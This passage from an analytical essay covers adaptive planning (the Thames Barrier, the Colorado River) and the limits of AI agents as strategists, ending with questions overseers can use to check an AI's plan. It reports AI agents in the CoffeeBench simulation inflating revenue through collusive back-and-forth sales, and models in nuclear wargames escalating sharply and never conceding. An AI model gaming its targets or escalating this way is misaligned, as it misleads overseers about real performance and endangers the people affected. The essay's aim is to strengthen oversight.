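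A trigger has to come early enough to leave time to act. The plan assumes that the Thames Barrier will need replacing in 2070, but the deadline for choosing a replacement is 2040. In Han and colleagues' finance simulation, funding arrives one to six months after an agent requests it, so an agent that waited until it had three months of cash left would run out about half the time, even if its request succeeded.

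The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the first full review of the Thames plan brought the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier forward by 15 years, to 2050. The review also moved the choice of a replacement for the barrier from 2050 to 2040, and kept every option open until then.

*Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had expected, so the replacement date could stay at 2070. Sea level alone would not have prompted the upstream change, but the barrier was also closing more often. The agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance, which makes the barrier less reliable. Higher defences upstream would let more high tides pass, so the barrier could close less often. The agency's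 press release attributed the earlier dates to accelerating sea-level rise and better climate models. This is consistent with the monitoring, since the original plan may already have allowed for some acceleration.

One objection to triggers is that people choose them from past data too. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) reports that the sea at Southend rose by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected. Over the previous 70 years, it had risen more slowly than projected. A rule to act when the rise exceeds the projection would therefore have led to action if it used the shorter period, but not the longer one.

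Adaptive planning still requires choosing a window, but it can make the choice less important. A trigger based on what the barrier can withstand depends less on the sea following its old pattern than a trigger based on a trend does. Several indicators are better than one, as the upstream defences show. A bad trigger is easier to correct if the next review is five years away and the options are still open. None of this helps if the only useful signal is a rare event, because detecting a change may take longer than the plan lasts.

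### Do these methods improve real decisions?

There is little direct evidence on how best to make these decisions. In 2012, RAND researchers helped the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams on the Colorado River, use robust decision making to study the next 50 years of the river basin. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes the drought there as unexpectedly long and severe. The unexpected drought supports planning for more than one future, but nobody knows what the bureau would have decided without the method, or whether the result would have been worse.

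The clearest measured benefit comes from a much shorter horizon. At Lake Mendocino in California, operators used weather forecasts to manage the reservoir more flexibly. RAND reports that this increased stored water by 19% after one winter, and that such methods work only if the operating rules are flexible. But weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right. The Thames plan shows that an institution can set triggers, check them and change its dates, which many institutions fail to do. It will take decades to learn whether the new dates are better than the old ones.

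The case for adaptive plans therefore rests mostly on the arithmetic. These plans are most useful when the first step takes few resources, the alternatives stay open, and a reasonably reliable signal arrives in time. A government deciding whether to enter a war may have none of these advantages.

### The case against trusting AI with strategy

An AI agent could carry out most of these calculations, so it may seem natural to let it make the decision as well. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, argue against this by distinguishing prediction from judgement. Prediction fills in missing information, while judgement determines which outcomes are worth pursuing and at what cost. As AI makes prediction cheaper, they expect good judgement to become more valuable. They divide military tasks as follows:

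| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Automation works well, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as in choosing targets |
| **Difficult judgements** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

They add that data can stop being relevant when the mission or the environment changes, and that people are needed to notice when this happens and why. An enemy who faces good predictions also has a reason to change the problem so that those predictions no longer apply. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), concludes that relying more on AI will make people more important in war.

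Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, makes a similar case about surprise attacks. In 1962, the US went 38 days without flying spy planes over Cuba. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, since it had never done such a thing before. Brenner thinks a system trained on historical data would tend to make the same mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), however, he expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasts.

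Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that command needs abductive reasoning, which means forming a plausible explanation for something puzzling. They say machine learning is inductive, generalising from earlier cases, and that more data and computing power can't close the gap.

These arguments differ in strength. Sparse data is a serious problem, but it affects people too. Human analysts misread the Soviet Union in 1962, and Brenner's other examples include Israel's military intelligence chief in 1973 and the US officers who refused to rehearse an attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Officials have not obviously improved since. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". Sparse data is a reason to trust any strategist less, and it favours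 people only if they use the available data better.

Data on strategic decisions isn't always sparse. A firm may make only a few large acquisitions, but a model can learn from thousands of other firms. In *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making*, Qu, Kumar and Tong (2026) trained models on 10,590 company takeovers from 1976 to 2012, then predicted how the stock market would react to 2,647 later ones. Buyers could have gained more by dropping the deals with negative predictions. However, investors' first reaction to a takeover is not the same as its success ten years later, for which there is much less data.

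The claim that systems trained on past data can't reason abductively at all now looks too strong. In the locked-door test described earlier, the agent wrote down possible explanations for unexpected results and then tested them, which is a simple form of abduction. The test doesn't show that AI can do the same in a war, where testing an explanation may get people killed.

The argument from judgement holds even if AI comes to forecast better than people do. Whether a country should risk a recession to protect an ally depends on what its people value and who has the authority to decide, so more accurate predictions would inform the choice but not settle it.

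### The scale problem

AI systems are usually trained on episodes far shorter than the periods that strategic decisions cover. This raises the "scale problem", the concern that a system trained on episodes of a certain length will be unreliable over longer periods. For example, a system trained only on fifteen-second episodes can learn how objects fall, but probably not how a political movement grows.

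Some long processes are made of short ones. On a ten-hour train journey, passengers move along with the train at every moment, so a system that can model one minute can predict the rest. This fails when something important barely changes within each short period. A quantity that grows by 0.01% a day rises by 0.15% in fifteen days, which is easy to miss, but by 44% in ten years. Much of what matters in politics is also hidden, such as people's loyalties and private plans.

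One reply is that language models can read about long periods instead of living through them. A historian of a revolution compresses decades into a few pages and picks out the causes that mattered. A model trained on centuries of records has data on many more financial crashes than any banker has experienced. Even short tasks give a model some reason to learn about the long run. For example, knowing that an employee plans to resign in three months helps predict whether he will accept a bribe in the next ten minutes.

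These replies are convincing about knowledge of the world but less convincing about planning. A system can know how companies decline without having learned which of its own decisions would cause a decline five years later. Written history also leaves out much of what a chief executive learns from seeing a plan fail. Rare events are also more likely to occur during a long plan, although a longer horizon gives an agent more time to correct its mistakes.

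*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, separates three things people often confuse: the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can process at once, and whether information lasts between sessions. An agent can complete a long task with a short context if it summarises well, and a very large context doesn't give it memory between sessions. The survey finds that models' abilities have grown faster than their reliability on long tasks, partly because small errors accumulate.

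When Chen and colleagues shortened their software-company simulation from 500 days to 50, every model they tried still finished with less money than it started with. Horizon length is therefore unlikely to be the only difficulty. But this is a rough test. Costs come before revenue, so 50 days may be too short to make a profit, and the result can't show that the models would have planned equally well over both periods.

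### What the wargames show

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each side predicted the other's next move before choosing its own. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, often by escalating sharply near the end.

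GPT-5.2's opponents kept relying on its earlier restraint. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. In another game, Gemini 3 Flash noted that repeated empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only another threat. The forecasting agent did something similar when it found out why the EU's sanctions pattern might have ended and then ignored that reason.

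Part of the failure may come from the game's design. Payne gave the models a memory in which recent behaviour counted most and older behaviour faded, except for major betrayals. Deadlines also appeared only in certain scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate their effect from the scenario's. GPT-5.2 did adapt to the new conditions, but it won through nuclear escalation, which is not a strategy to recommend.

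More important for adaptive plans, no model ever made a concession, even when it was losing. An agent like that may state a sensible trigger for withdrawing and then fail to withdraw when the trigger is met.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of MBA students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second, which is about what random choice would give with three to six options. Some of this fall comes from a change in the mix of scenarios, because the first round included 18 decisions about a wildfire, the scenario with the highest agreement, and the second included none. The fall alone therefore doesn't show that the models lost track as events unfolded. The students' choices were also not necessarily right.

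Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In the first, a planning team asked an AI tool for a plan, which turned out to require resources the team didn't have. One member still defended the plan after the problem emerged because "the machine said it was okay". In the second, the tool didn't raise the question of Taiwan during a simulated crisis with China. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that AI can't reason abductively, but the students had also missed Taiwan, and an experienced facilitator noticed the omission.

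They acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal. The tool also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The first exercise is still a useful warning about people, who may find a better model even harder to question.

### Business results from 2026

AI has done better in newer tests, but the tests are hard to compare. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, published in June, the best AI run, by Claude Fable 5, ended with $12.6 million, while the program with fixed rules ended with $15.8 million. In September's *CEO Arena*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol clearly beat a fixed program. Starting with $500,000, they gained an average of $117,000 and $98,000, while the program lost $47,000. Qwen 3.8 Max made a small average profit that wasn't stable across repeated runs, and the other five models did worse than the program.

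GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both tests. It lost to the fixed program in one and beat it in the other, so the difference between the tests must explain part of what looks like rapid progress. The first comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of their program in the simulation and reported the best, while a real company gets only one attempt. Neither test included human managers, so neither can show whether people would have done better.

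Some agents planned adaptively. The stronger agents in Chen and colleagues' test wrote more plans of the form "if this happens, do that". In *CEO Arena*, Qwen set explicit conditions for reversing its price and budget changes, while Astra repeatedly cut stock and capacity it wasn't using. Qwen barely made a profit, so stating when to reverse a decision is not enough.

An agent may also learn to satisfy a trigger without solving the problem behind it. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), AI agents ran competing firms in a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. When they had revenue targets, some pairs of rivals sold goods back and forth at inflated prices so both could record more revenue. If the retailer's agent had to meet a sales target for the five trial shops, it could do so by cutting prices until the shops lost money.

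### What to ask an AI strategist

An overseer can't check every step of an agent's reasoning, but can ask three questions before approving a plan. For the retailer, useful answers might be:

- **Which past cases did you rely on?** The sixty shops that opened before the discounter came. Without them, the recommendation would be home delivery.
- **What would make those cases irrelevant?** An average yearly profit below £400,000 at the five trial shops, or a loss of more than 15% of customers to the discounter.
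- **When will you check?** On 1 December 2029, six months before the right to buy the other sites expires.

The overseer can test the first answer by removing the sixty cases and asking a fresh copy of the agent for a recommendation. If the copy still proposes forty large shops, the original agent was probably relying on something else. The overseer can test the second answer by adding a cause that would end the pattern, such as a new tax on car parks. An agent that mentions the tax but barely changes its forecast has the weakness that Payne found in his wargames.

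The third answer needs enforcement. The overseer can fund only five shops until the review is done, and can have someone other than the agent measure the profits. These precautions also suit human strategists, who may be just as reluctant to admit that the past they relied on no longer applies.
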